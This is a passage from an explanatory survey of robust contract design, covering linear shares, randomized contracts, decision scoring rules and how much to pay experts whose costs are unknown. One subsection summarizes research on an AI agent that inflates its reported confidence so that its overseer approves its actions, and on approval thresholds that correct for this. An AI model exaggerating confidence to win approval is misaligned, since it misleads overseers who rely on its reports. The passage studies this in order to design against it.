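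This result assumes that the client knows everything the consultant can do, which is a strong assumption. If she does, she loses nothing by being cautious, because she still earns 50, the same as the best share earned her when she also knew the odds.

The principal may also not know how likely the agent thinks each output is, a case Rosenthal (2025) studies in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*. In the simplest version, the two agree on the average output at each effort level but may disagree on everything else. The best contract then pays nothing up to some threshold and a fixed share of any output above it. If the possible outputs extend far enough beyond the averages, the best contract is a fixed share with no threshold. In that case, offering a menu of contracts or choosing one at random doesn't improve the principal's guarantee.

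In one of Rosenthal's examples, output lies between 0 and 160. Low effort is free and brings in 40, medium effort costs 5 and brings in 80, and high effort costs 20 and brings in 120. A share of 3/8 makes every agent choose high effort and leaves the principal 75. She does slightly better by letting the agent keep everything above 80. An agent who thinks medium effort produces either 0 or 160 may choose it for the chance to keep 80, but she expects it to produce exactly 80, so she expects to pay nothing. Under high effort she expects output of 120 and pays 40, so she keeps 80 in both cases.

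If output can reach 250, this contract becomes risky. An agent who believes that low effort has a 16% chance of producing 250 values his pay at 27 and may not work at all, which leaves her 40. The 3/8 share still guarantees 75, and Rosenthal shows that no other contract guarantees more.

### When the client has work to do as well

A buyer of information often has to contribute something, such as access to her records. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, study a principal who must first supply an input that no contract can enforce. The agent can pay fees, so the model has no limited liability constraint. Without the input problem, the principal would sell the agent the whole output, but once she has sold it, she has no reason to supply the input.

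When the client has a single input to supply, the best contract is a share plus a fixed fee. The consultant's share is as high as it can be while still making the input worth her while. Suppose she must spend 16 preparing her records before he can do the study. If his share is α, her part of the output is guaranteed to be at least (1 − α)(100 − 16/α), which covers the 16 when α is between 20% and 80%. At 80%, the study earns him 64 after his own costs, and she can charge him all of it in advance. Her guarantee is then 64, out of a known surplus of 68 after both sides' costs.

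Linear contracts can lose this advantage when the principal has several possible levels of input, because a curved contract can make a low input so costly for her that the agent trusts her to choose a high one. Carroll and Bolte restore the argument for linear contracts by assuming enough uncertainty about the principal as well as the agent. The principal may know more of the agent's options than the person judging the contract does, even all of them, or she may have inputs nobody has foreseen.

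### Drawing the share at random

Carroll's theorem compares contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. She can do better by drawing the share at random and then showing the agent the result. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, work out the best way to randomize.

The client can guarantee herself a higher average by randomizing the share than by fixing it. In the earlier example, where the study costs 16 and saves 100 on average, a fixed share of 25% guarantees her 27, a fixed share of 50% guarantees her 34, and the best fixed share guarantees her 36. Suppose she instead offers 25% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. The worst hidden option at 50% is a free method that saves 68, which leaves her 34. But the consultant would also use that method at 25%, which would leave her 51. The worst hidden option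 at 25% is a free method that saves 36, which leaves her 27. But at 50% he would choose the study over that method, which would leave her 50. Her average is 40.8 in both cases, and no other set of hidden options makes it lower.

The guarantee rises further when the client draws from more possible shares. Kambhampati and colleagues show that it approaches the maximum, over all shares α, of (αE − c)/(−ln(1 − α)), where αE − c is the agent's profit from his best known action. For the study, this maximum is about 49, at α = 0.51. The client draws a share between 0 and 0.51, and the probability that it is at most a is ln(1 − a)/ln(1 − 0.51). Half of the draws fall below 0.3. In other jobs, the gain over a fixed share can be arbitrarily large.

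This weakens the case for a single fixed share but not the case for linearity. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that each contract in any lottery over contracts can be replaced with a linear one without making the lottery do worse, so the agent is still offered a plain percentage.

A lottery helps only if the agent's options don't depend on the draw. If the consultant looks for shortcuts after he learns his share, the client gets only 36 again. The 49 is also an average over draws. About a quarter of the draws fall below 16%, where the study doesn't pay for itself, so a client who hires once may well draw a share that gets her very little. The lottery suits a buyer who places many similar orders with providers whose methods are already in place.

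### When the agent can keep searching

In all of these models, the agent settles on one course of action. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) studies an agent who tries one project after another, pays for each, and hands over the best result. The principal again knows only one of his projects, but linear contracts are no longer the safest when the agent can search in this way.

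Suppose the consultant searches in this way, with savings of any size now possible, and the client offers him 40%. He starts with a free method that is sure to save slightly more than 80, which earns him 32. Going on to the study would add 8 to his pay with a chance of 1/2 and 48 with a chance of 1/4. That averages 16, which only matches the study's cost, so he stops and the client keeps 48, even though the study would have raised the saving by 40 on average. No fixed share guarantees the client more than 48.

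A debt contract avoids this. The client keeps everything up to a set level, as a lender would, and the consultant keeps the rest. Durandard and colleagues set the level so that the consultant's expected pay from the known project equals its cost. For the study that level is 136, because a saving of 200 pays him 64 and happens a quarter of the time, so his pay averages 16, which is the study's cost. A find of 80 now earns him nothing, so it gives him no reason to stop. Only a saving above 136 can make him skip the study, and then she already has 136. If the study is all he has, she keeps 84 on average, so the contract guarantees her the whole known surplus.

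Other contracts do equally well. The theorem requires only that the agent's expected pay from the known project equals its cost, and that he never gets more than the amount by which the result exceeds the known surplus of 84. When the principal knows several projects, she can't always secure the full surplus, but the best contract still pays nothing for low results.

The same debt contract guarantees nothing in Carroll's model:

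| Contract | Guarantee if he picks one method | Guarantee if he can keep searching |
|---|---|---|
| 40% share | 36 | 48 |
| Debt of 136 | 0 | 84 |

Under the debt contract, an agent who must pick one method has an incentive to take a long shot instead of doing the study. If he can keep searching, he tries the long shot and then does the study anyway, so his gambling does the client no harm. A researcher who can consult another source after a weak find is closer to the search model, while a consultant with one report to write before a deadline is closer to Carroll's.

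### What the caution costs

The safest contract therefore depends on which surprises the principal allows for, and she must decide this before applying any of these theorems. Durandard and colleagues conclude that natural changes to the set of possibilities are likely to change the best design, as Wojciech Olszewski argued in 2025.

Judging a contract by its worst case also ignores how likely that case is. If the consultant can only do the one study and has no hidden options, a 40% share leaves the client 60 when a 16% share would have left her 84, so the protection costs her 24. If the only danger is a free shortcut that is nearly worthless to her, choosing 40% over 16% makes sense only when she thinks the chance of such a shortcut is above about 29%. Even then, a 20% share would be enough to stop the consultant from taking the shortcut, and it would cost her only 4 more than the 16% share.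 She needs 40% only if she thinks the consultant might have a free method that is more than half as good as the study.

The worst case can also be a strange thing to fear. For the 40% share, the worst case is that the agent has a free method that saves 60. A client who knew about that method would pay next to nothing and keep almost all of the 60. Carroll shows more generally that when the best guarantee comes from a positive share, a principal who learned the agent's options before writing the contract could always earn more than her guarantee.

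Caution can even change which work the client pays for. In the example, a quick look yields 40 at a cost of 4, and a full study yields 100 at a cost of 34. Under the square-root rule, the client's guarantee is 18.7 for the quick look and 17.4 for the study, so a cautious client offers 32% and the consultant takes the quick look. If he has no hidden options, she keeps 27, but with a 50% share he would have done the study and she would have kept 50. Since the 50% share already guarantees her 16, she gives up 23 in this case to raise her guarantee by less than 3.

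In a passage that Dütting and colleagues quote, Carroll describes the result as a way to make guarantees "with very little information". He doesn't ask readers to take the model literally. The inequality behind the result holds for any share α paid to the agent, even one the client chose for other reasons. Her expected payoff is at least (1 − α)/α times the profit he could make from an action she knows he has, whatever else he can do.

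## Does a share of the outcome make an expert tell the truth?

An expert who advises on a decision gives the client only a report on which option is best and, perhaps, how it is likely to turn out, whereas a consultant who finds a saving can hand over the saving itself. The client sees results only for the option she takes, so the expert's advice determines which of his claims she can test.

### Advice that picks its own test

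The obvious way to get honest forecasts is to pay for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the probability he stated and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. For an event that nobody can influence, such as tomorrow's rain, the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report maximises the forecaster's expected pay. If he believes the chance is p and says so, his expected loss is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain.

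Suppose a client must choose between two options. Option A has a 0.5 chance of paying 100, and option B has a 0.99 chance of paying 10. She follows the expert's recommendation and charges him the Brier loss on his forecast for that option. If he recommends A, he expects to lose 0.25, and if he recommends B, about 0.01. So he recommends B and forecasts it accurately, which leaves the client with 9.9 on average instead of 50. He would do even better by recommending an option that was certain to fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with a similar example in *Decision Scoring Rules*.

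Competition between experts doesn't remove the problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts bet on how each option would turn out and the client cancels all bets on the options she rejects. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses such a market to choose between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays him for improving on the previous forecast, using a version of the Brier score.

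If the expert reports honestly, the company picks wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company picks solar, and he expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. His lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%, and nobody can catch him, because the wind project never happens.

### Which forecasts the client can get

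Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first pointed out this flaw in 2010. They studied a client who always takes the option that looks best, where each option either succeeds or fails. She can still reward the expert for naming the best option and stating its true chance of success, but not with a symmetric rule, which treats success and failure alike. The expert's expected pay for an honest forecast has to rise with the chance of success, or he would recommend a less promising option. Under a symmetric rule such as the Brier score, his expected pay is the same for an honest forecast of 10% as for one of 90%.

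Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the client can reward honesty about even less when there are more than two possible outcomes. She can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about the recommendation and the average value of the recommended option, but not about that option's risk or the chance of any particular result.

To see why, compare an option that pays 100 for certain with one that pays 0 or 200 with equal chance. Suppose the expert's expected pay for an honest report were higher for the safe option. If the risky option's average rose slightly, to 101, his expected pay would still be higher for the safe option, so he would recommend it even though it was worse. His expected pay must therefore be the same whenever two options have the same average, which means the contract can't reward him for getting the rest of the forecast right.

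The client can learn more if she is willing to choose at random. In the scheme that Chen and colleagues develop, the expert forecasts the outcome of every option, and the client gives each option some chance of being chosen. She scores his forecast for the option she chose and divides that score by the probability of choosing it. Suppose there are two options, and she chooses the better-looking one 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. She scores the forecast for the less attractive option only one time in twenty, but multiplies that score by twenty. On average the expert earns what he would if she could test every forecast, so he does best by forecasting accurately and gains nothing by steering her choice.

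To get this honesty in the example with options A and B above, the client takes B 5% of the time, which costs her 2 on average. She must also keep her promise to take an option she believes is worse, and the expert must accept a small chance of a very large payment or loss. A strict incentive for honesty about every option requires her to take each one sometimes, because if she will never choose a certain option, the expert can change his forecast for it without affecting his pay, as long as her choice stays the same.

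If she asks only for a recommendation, she doesn't need to randomise. Chen and colleagues show that she can reward an honest recommendation for a wide class of preferences, including wanting the highest average value. The class excludes, for example, preferring a coin toss between two projects to having either of them for certain.

The problem also disappears when the result depends on an outside event that the client will observe whatever she does. An importer who asks whether to buy dollars now or next month will learn next month's exchange rate either way. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring such advice by the value the recommended action would have had, whether or not the client followed it. The importer could then pay her adviser a share of what his recommendation would have earned.

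### Selling the expert shares in the project

A decision scoring rule pays an expert based on his recommendation, his forecast and the outcome of the option the client takes. Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which of these rules are proper, meaning the expert can't gain by being dishonest. The simplest proper rule is the linear contract, which pays the expert a share α of the outcome. It is proper because that share is worth most to him when he recommends the best option.

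All the other proper rules are built from linear contracts. For any forecast m of the option's average value, the expert's expected pay can depend on the option only through its true average, so his pay must be a straight line in the outcome y. The line can't slope downwards, or he would gain by recommending a worse option. By choosing a forecast, the expert therefore chooses a share of the outcome and a flat sum. He picks the line with the highest expected pay at the average he believes in, and the rule is proper if this is always the line for his honest forecast.

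As with the consultant's choice of effort, the expert's best expected pay follows the upper envelope of a set of lines. Call it F. An envelope of lines is always convex, meaning that it is straight or curves upwards. The line for forecast m has to touch F at m, which gives the general formula:

pay = F(m) + f(m)(y − m)

Here f(m), the slope of F at m, is also the expert's share. The argument builds on Frongillo and Kash's *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), which covers all rules under which expected pay is linear in the expert's beliefs.

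The rule my − m²/2 is a simple example, with F(m) = m²/2. Let y and m be in thousands of dollars and the expert's pay in dollars. A forecast of 100 then gives him $100 for every $1,000 the project earns, which is a 10% share, minus a charge of $5,000. His expected pay depends on his forecast and on the project's true average:

| Forecast | Contract he gets | Pay if true average is 50 | Pay if it is 100 | Pay if it is 150 |
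|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% share minus $1,250 | $1,250 | $3,750 | $6,250 |
| 100 | 10% share minus $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 150 | 15% share minus $11,250 | −$3,750 | $3,750 | $11,250 |

In each column the honest forecast pays best. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such a rule as a sale of shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 for every $1,000 the project earns, and the price starts at zero and rises by $1 with each share sold. An expert who expects the project to earn $100,000 values a share at $100, so he buys until the price reaches $100. He pays $5,000 in total for 100 shares. The client can infer his forecast from the number he buys, and because he owns shares, he also wants her to choose the best project. Under a linear contract, she gives him a fixed number of shares and offers no more for sale.

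### Why a straight line points the expert at the right evidence

The curved rule seems better than a plain share because it rewards an accurate forecast as well as the right recommendation, but it also changes which evidence the expert wants to collect.

Suppose the client is about to choose a project that is equally likely to be worth $50,000 or $150,000, so it averages $100,000. A rival project is equally likely to be worth $110,000 or −$20,000, so it averages $45,000. The expert has time to find out the value of only one of them. If he investigates the first project, the evidence is worth nothing to the client, because she will choose that project whatever he finds: even $50,000 is more than the rival's average. If he investigates the rival, half the time she will switch and gain $10,000, so that evidence is worth $5,000 on average.

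| What the expert finds out | Worth to the client | Rise in his pay under my − m²/2 | Rise under a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the chosen project is worth 50 or 150 | $0 | $1,250 | $0 |
| Whether the rival is worth 110 or −20 | $5,000 | $525 | $500 |

Without any evidence, the expert forecasts 100 and expects $5,000 under the curved rule. If he investigates the chosen project, he earns either $1,250 or $11,250, which averages $6,250. If he investigates the rival, he earns $6,050 when she switches and $5,000 when she doesn't, which averages $5,525. So the curved rule makes him investigate the project she would choose anyway.

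It follows from the characterisation that only linear rules avoid this. Evidence that doesn't change the decision can move the expert's forecast up or down, but it leaves the average forecast where it was. If F is curved, spreading the forecasts out raises the average of F, so the expert gains. If F is straight, he gains nothing. Under a linear contract any evidence is worth exactly α times as much to him as to the client, so he ranks all possible investigations as she would. (He will still skip those that cost him more than his share of the benefit.)

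A curved rule does this harm only when the expert chooses what to investigate, not when he already has his information or when it all arrives in one package.

### What the client gives up

An expert paid a pure share of the outcome has a reason to recommend the best option, but not to forecast its results accurately. If option A is better than option B, he recommends A, but he earns the same whether he gives it a 50% or a 90% chance of success, so he has no reason either to exaggerate or to tell the truth. The client learns which option is best but little about what to expect from it.

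How much she loses depends on why she wants the forecast. If she needs it to decide how much stock to order, she can treat each order size as a separate option and ask the expert to recommend one. His share then gives him a stake in that decision too. But if she has to report expected earnings to a bank, for example, a recommendation won't be enough.

She could combine a share with a weak reward for accuracy, such as a 10% share plus a tenth of the curved rule. Investigating the rival would then raise the expert's pay by $552.50 and investigating the chosen project by only $125, so he would make the right choice. But a forecast that is wrong by 50 would cost him only $125, a tenth of what it cost under the full curved rule. The incentive to be accurate and the temptation to collect useless evidence both come from the curve in F, so she can't weaken one without weakening the other.

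She can also use an ordinary accuracy score for anything her decision doesn't affect. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a share plus a Brier score for such facts is still proper. A company could pay its adviser a share of the product's earnings and separately score his forecast of next year's interest rate.

Another solution is to divide the work between two experts. The first recommends an option and gets a share of the outcome. The second forecasts how that option will turn out and is paid according to a Brier score. The second expert has no influence over the choice, so he can't favor options that are easier to forecast.

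If both experts might know something about which option is best, the limits apply again. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when each expert's information could point to any conclusion, his pay must follow a proper decision scoring rule. So no expert may bet against the project, since he would then profit from recommending a bad one. The client also can't pay experts for how much they change her mind, as a prediction market does. To reward more useful information, she has to base an expert's pay on what access to his information was worth to her before she saw it.

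### Experts with a stake in the decision

So far the expert has cared only about his fee. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the ceremony is held there.

Suppose this gain is worth 5 to him, the mayor moves indoors if the chance of rain is at least 50%, and she charges him 100 times the Brier loss. If he believes the chance is 30%, reporting 50% instead costs him 100 × 0.2² = 4 on average, but he gains 5 from the change of venue, so he lies. To prevent this, the mayor can deduct 5 from his pay whenever she books the hall. The deduction cancels his gain, leaving only the accuracy score. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for such an expert has this form, a proper score minus his benefit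 from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal how she will decide, as long as he can verify afterwards what she did.

The mayor has to know the expert's stake. If she deducts 5 but moving the ceremony indoors is worth 6 to him, he still gains 1 from the move. But he will now lie only if the true chance of rain is between 40% and 50%, because a bigger lie would cost him more than 1. In that range the mayor is nearly indifferent between indoors and outdoors, so she loses little. Boutilier shows in general that if she knows each of the expert's possible benefits to within δ, he can gain at most 2δ by misreporting.

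The forecaster may also refuse to take part if he expects the mayor to book the hall without his advice. The mayor then has to compensate him for giving up his preferred venue. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests already match the client's.

The same deduction works with a revenue share when the decision affects the outcome, unlike the mayor's choice of where to hold her ceremony, which doesn't affect the rain. Suppose one project is worth 100 and another 90, and the expert privately gains 2 if the client picks the second. If the client pays him only a share, it must be at least 20% for him to recommend the first. If the client can also deduct 2 from his pay whenever she picks the second, any positive share is enough.

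### When the client's own approval rule distorts the report

Sometimes the expert has a stake in the decision itself. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an AI agent that reports how confident it is that an action will succeed, and a principal who uses the report to decide whether to let it act. The agent earns an accuracy score but also values approval. The principal can't offset this value with a deduction, because it isn't a payment made through her.

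In the main example, the principal wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success. She penalizes the agent by the Brier loss, and the agent values approval at 0.09. If she approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a 10% chance of success can report 0.4, which raises its expected penalty by 0.3² = 0.09, exactly the value of approval. Every agent with a chance between 10% and 40% therefore gets approved.

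She can correct for this by raising the bar to 0.7. An agent with a 40% chance is only just willing to exaggerate that far, and an agent with a lower chance isn't. She now approves exactly the actions she wants, but a report of 0.7 can mean any chance from 40% to 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a bar of this kind works for any strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth so much that an agent at the 40% threshold would claim to be certain.

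A gentler rule would keep the reports more informative. If the probability of approval equalled the report, each agent below the top of the scale would exaggerate by the same 0.045, and she could subtract it. But under this rule she would approve some bad actions and reject some good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, under the same limit on the value of approval, the best approval rule is never a straight line, though it doesn't have to be a sudden jump. In the example, the chance of approval can rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7, but any rule whose steepest slope is gentler gets some decisions wrong.

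So a principal who only has to approve or reject loses nothing from the exaggeration, but anyone else who relies on the reported confidence may be misled. If the principal could charge for approval, she would get honest reports, but her decisions would be no better.

### Telling a good adviser from a bad one

It is also hard to judge experts by their record when no one sees how the alternatives would have turned out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a decision-maker and a rival adviser, such as a government and its opposition. An outside observer sees what both propose but only the results of the decision-maker's choices. If both propose what they believe is best, as a revenue share would encourage them to do, the observer can't tell from the record whether following the adviser would have worked better.

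The observer can learn more if the two compete to be judged better informed. Babichenko studies scoring tests, which score each round and pick a winner by the average. When both choose at the same time, there is a test that identifies the better-informed side in the long run. With two options, the decision-maker gains the value of the outcome if the two choices match and loses it if they differ.

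But the test gives the decision-maker a reason to be unpredictable instead of choosing well. If everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, she picks the better one only 10% of the time. With two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can also guarantee more than half the value of good decisions, and tossing a coin already achieves half.

If one side sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test works in general. One does work when one option is safe and the adviser speaks first, as in the launch example. It ignores products that the company shelves and compares the result of each launch with the 0 that shelving would have earned. The adviser loses points if he was wrong and gains them if he was right. A better-informed manager can then win by launching a product that she knows will fail, if the adviser recommended it, because only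 the failure will show that he was wrong. She also loses points by launching a good product that he was right to recommend. Babichenko finds that tests outside this class can do much better if the observer accepts some chance of picking the wrong side in return for better decisions.

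## How large a share should an expert get when the cost of information is unknown?

Any positive share of the profit, however small, gives an expert who already knows the answer a reason to recommend the best option. The size of the share matters when the expert has to pay to find the answer. In the launch example, a company that knew the study cost 16 would offer 16%. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what the company should offer when it knows neither the cost nor what the expert could learn.

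In the model, the expert gets a share of the improvement over what the company would earn on average without advice. That average is zero in the launch example. The company doesn't know how likely each possible cost is, so it judges a contract by its worst case.

### Why the guarantee is not a percentage

No contract can guarantee the company a useful percentage of the first best whatever the study costs. Suppose the study is worth 100 and costs 99. The first best is then 1, and the company can get some of it only if the expert expects to be paid at least 99. If the study turns out to cost 1, the same contract still pays him at least 99, and the company keeps at most 1 out of a possible 99. The percentage a contract can guarantee shrinks as the highest possible cost approaches the full value of the information.

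Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a percentage guarantee against a lower benchmark, the surplus that would be available if every study cost 1/α times as much, where α is the expert's share. This matches Carroll's guarantee for an agent with unknown options. If the expert gets half, the guarantee is zero once the study costs more than half its value.

They therefore look for the contract with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the first best and what the company gets. A study that costs 99 and is worth 100 hardly matters under this measure, because the company loses only 1 by missing it.

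### One expert gets half

Suppose the company offers a share α and the study is worth 100. It can go wrong in two ways:

- The study is free. The company pays 100α for something that cost nothing, so its regret is 100α.
- The study costs slightly more than 100α. The expert doesn't do it, and the company misses a surplus of almost 100 − 100α.

A larger share makes the first loss bigger and the second smaller. The two losses are equal when α is one half, and the regret is then at most 50, half the value of the information.

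| Cost of the study | First best | Does the expert study? | Company keeps | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes | 50 | 50 |
| 16 | 84 | Yes | 50 | 34 |
| 50 | 50 | Yes | 50 | 0 |
| 51 | 49 | No | 0 | 49 |
| 90 | 10 | No | 0 | 10 |

The limit also holds when the expert can choose among many studies. Let v be the value of the study that the first best requires and c its cost. With a half share, the expert could make v/2 − c from that study, so his profit is at least this much. The company also gets half but bears none of the cost, so it earns at least v/2 − c. The first best is v − c, so the company falls short of it by at most v/2.

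No payment rule has a lower worst-case regret than a half share. If the best information is worth 100, a rule that keeps the regret to 50 can pay at most 50 on average when that information is free. If the information costs slightly less than 50, the company would miss out on more than 50 by not getting it, so the expert's expected pay must rise by at least 50 when he does the work. The average payment must therefore be exactly 50. This must hold whether the 100 is a certain gain or a half chance of 200, because the company doesn't know what kind of information the expert will find. Only a payment that is linear in the outcome has the same average in all such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the half share is the only rule that achieves the lowest worst-case regret, even if the company knows what the best information is worth.

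If the company knew everything except the cost, its worst-case regret would still be 50, but it could use other contracts. In the launch example, it could pay the expert 100 for a successful launch and charge him 1,000 for a failed one. An expert who had done the study would never pay the 1,000, so he would expect to earn 50, as he does under the half share.

Drawing the share at random helps here, as it did when the agent had unknown options. If the company tosses a coin to choose between a share of one third and a share of five ninths, and shows the expert the result before he decides whether to study, the company's average regret is at most 44. If it draws the share from the best possible distribution, the limit falls to about 37. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem covers only contracts that don't randomize the share.

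A half share is a lot to pay for a study that may cost 1, and the company can offer less if it can rule out high costs. If it knows that the study costs at most 20, for example, it could offer 20% and its regret would never exceed 20. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a 2013 paper by Sylvain Chassang that similarly bases the share on an upper limit on the cost of information relative to its value.

### The landlord and the sharecropper

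Decades earlier, economists had found that a half share was the safest choice in a different problem. *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information* (Hurwicz and Shapiro, 1977) studies a landlord who lets a worker keep part of the crop. Producing an amount y costs the worker ay², and the landlord doesn't know a. A worker who keeps a fraction k produces k/(2a), which leaves the landlord k(1 − k)/(2a). This is largest at k = 1/2, whatever a is.

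At a half share, the landlord gets 1/(8a). If he knew a, he could design a reward that brought him almost 1/(4a), so the half share gets him half of what he could have had, whatever a is. Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that no other reward schedule, even one with kinks or jumps, guarantees him as large a fraction.

A percentage guarantee is possible in their model because a worker with high costs produces less but doesn't stop working, whereas the expert in the launch example either does the study or does nothing. But the landlord's half depends on how the worker's costs rise with output. If the landlord knew that costs rose with the cube of output, he would earn more from every worker by giving the worker a third of the crop instead of half. Oesterheld and Conitzer's half share requires no assumption about the pattern of costs.

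### Several experts

The company may want to hire several experts, each of whom can learn something different. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume the company sees only their joint report and can't tell who contributed what, so it gives each expert a fixed share of the outcome.

A company that gives each of n experts a share α of the information's value has two worst cases. If all the information is free, the company regrets paying out nα of the value. If only one expert can find anything useful, and his cost is slightly above his share, he won't look for it, and the company loses the 1 − α it could have kept by paying him slightly more. The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, at α = 1/(n + 1), so the company keeps the same share as each expert.

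| Number of experts | Share for each | Worst-case regret if the information is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.7 |
| 4 | 20% | 80 |
| 9 | 10% | 90 |

More experts make the guarantee worse because the company doesn't know which of them can help. It has to offer each one enough that he would work even if no one else did, and it pays all of them. As with one expert, no other rule has a lower worst-case regret, for much the same reason.

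With several experts, what they expect of each other also affects the result. Suppose the right decision depends on two facts, each useless without the other, and each of two experts can check one of them at a cost of 1. If each gets a third of the outcome and both work, each makes about 32. But an expert who expects the other to do nothing will also do nothing, because his own finding would be worthless. Both working and both doing nothing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither expert can gain by changing his behaviour alone. If both do nothing, the company's regret is 98.

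The limit of n/(n + 1) therefore applies only to the equilibrium that is best for the company. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the experts settle on an equilibrium with a higher regret, all of them would earn more by carrying out the first-best plan, so experts who talk to each other might manage to leave that equilibrium. But the first-best plan may not be an equilibrium, since one expert may prefer to let the others do the work. The model also assumes that the experts know exactly what the others can learn and at what cost, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider only approximately realistic.

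### Why equal experts should get unequal shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when a company can choose experts who are all able to help, as it often can, it can give away less, but only if it pays them different shares. In the simplest case, every expert can buy any one piece of information, all pieces cost the same, and leaving one out either makes the rest worthless or makes no difference. This might describe a company that can't legally launch until its research is complete.

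For two experts, the best shares are 40% and 20%. If the information is worth 100, three cases each produce a regret of up to 60:

- The information is free, and the company gives away 60.
- The company needs one piece, which costs slightly more than 40. Neither expert buys it, and the company misses a surplus of almost 60.
- The company needs two pieces, which cost slightly more than 20 each. The expert with the 20% share won't buy his, so the company again misses almost 60.

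If each expert got a third instead, the regrets would be about 67, 67 and 33. The last regret is low because little surplus is left to miss out on when two pieces each cost more than 33, so the second expert's share is larger than it needs to be. If the company cuts that share to 20% and raises the first expert's to 40%, it gives away less in total and can still afford one expensive piece.

When a company with n experts needs k pieces of information, the k-th largest share, α_k, is the one that matters. If it falls just short of covering that expert's cost, the company misses a surplus of almost 1 − kα_k of the information's value. Making this loss the same for every k requires shares in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The k-th share is 1/(k(h + 1)), where h is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and the regret is at most h/(h + 1) of the value. For ten experts, the shares run from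 25% down to 2.5%, and the worst-case regret is 75% of the value, compared with 91% under the general rule.

If costs can differ by up to a factor of two, the best shares for two experts are 37.5% and 25%. With n experts, each share gets closer to 1/(n + 1) as the possible range of costs widens. The experts look identical to the company, so it can decide by lot who gets the larger share.

### When the expert cannot pay for a loss

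An expert with a half share owes the company 100 if he recommends a launch that fails. If the company forgives this debt, he has no reason to study, because he is paid as much for always saying "launch", whatever his share. A company that offers half and follows this uninformed advice loses 50 on average, because it pays the expert 100 after each success and bears the whole 200 loss after each failure. If the study would have cost 16, the company's regret is 134, compared with 34 when the expert must pay his debt.

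Carroll's remedy, which he summarises in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, applies when the company eventually learns the state of the world, here whether the market for the product was good or bad, even if the product never launches. The company pays a share of what the recommended decision would have earned, minus an amount that depends only on the state. The expert can't influence the state, so the subtraction doesn't change what he gains by studying. The company can therefore subtract, in each state, the largest amount that leaves no payment negative.

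In a good market, the worst decision earns 0, so there is nothing to subtract. In a bad market, the worst decision earns −200, and subtracting this means adding 200. The payments become:

| Recommendation | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 200α | 0 |
| Don't launch | 0 | 200α |

An informed expert always gets 200α, while one who guesses gets 100α on average. The difference is the same as under a share with full liability, so a 16% share is again enough. At that share, the informed expert gets 32, the same as the earlier payment for correct advice and twice the average payment to an expert who can cover losses.

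The company can reduce the payments further by basing them on a shorter list of decisions, an arrangement Carroll calls a restricted investment contract. The expert names the best decision overall and the best one on the shorter list. The company follows the first recommendation but pays him according to the second.

Suppose the company could also launch on a large scale, which would earn 240 in a good market and lose 600 in a bad one. If this option is on the list, the company has to add 600 in a bad market. An informed expert then gets 420α on average and one who guesses gets 300α. The share that covers the cost of the study is 13.3%, and the average payment is 56. If the company leaves the large launch off the list, it pays only 32, and it can still launch on a large scale when the expert reports a good market. But the expert then has no reason to investigate questions that affect only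 the scale of the launch.

Carroll proves that, under fairly general conditions, a contract of this kind gives the best guarantee when the principal knows some of the expert's methods but not all of them. The guarantee can be very small. If the company knows only of the study that costs 16, the best share to offer the expert is 28%, which guarantees the company slightly less than 3. If the expert could pay for losses, a 40% share would guarantee the company 36.

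Limited liability also removes the regret guarantee in this example. With a 16% share and a study that costs slightly more than 16, the expert guesses and collects 16. The company also misses a surplus of almost 84, so its regret is about 100, the same as the maximum regret from hiring nobody. No other set of non-negative payments guarantees lower regret if the cost can be anything up to 100. Under any such contract, an expert can earn by guessing at least as much as the most expensive study the contract covers would cost, so the company loses at least as much in wasted pay as it saves by ignoring more expensive studies.

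### When the state is seen only after a launch

The company can make the payments in the table only if it knows how a shelved product would have done. If it sees the market only after a launch, it has to pay the same for every "don't launch" recommendation, including one from an expert who hasn't studied. The cheapest contract is then the earlier one for a penniless expert, which pays 64 for a success, 32 for no launch and 0 for a failure, and costs the company 48 on average instead of 32.

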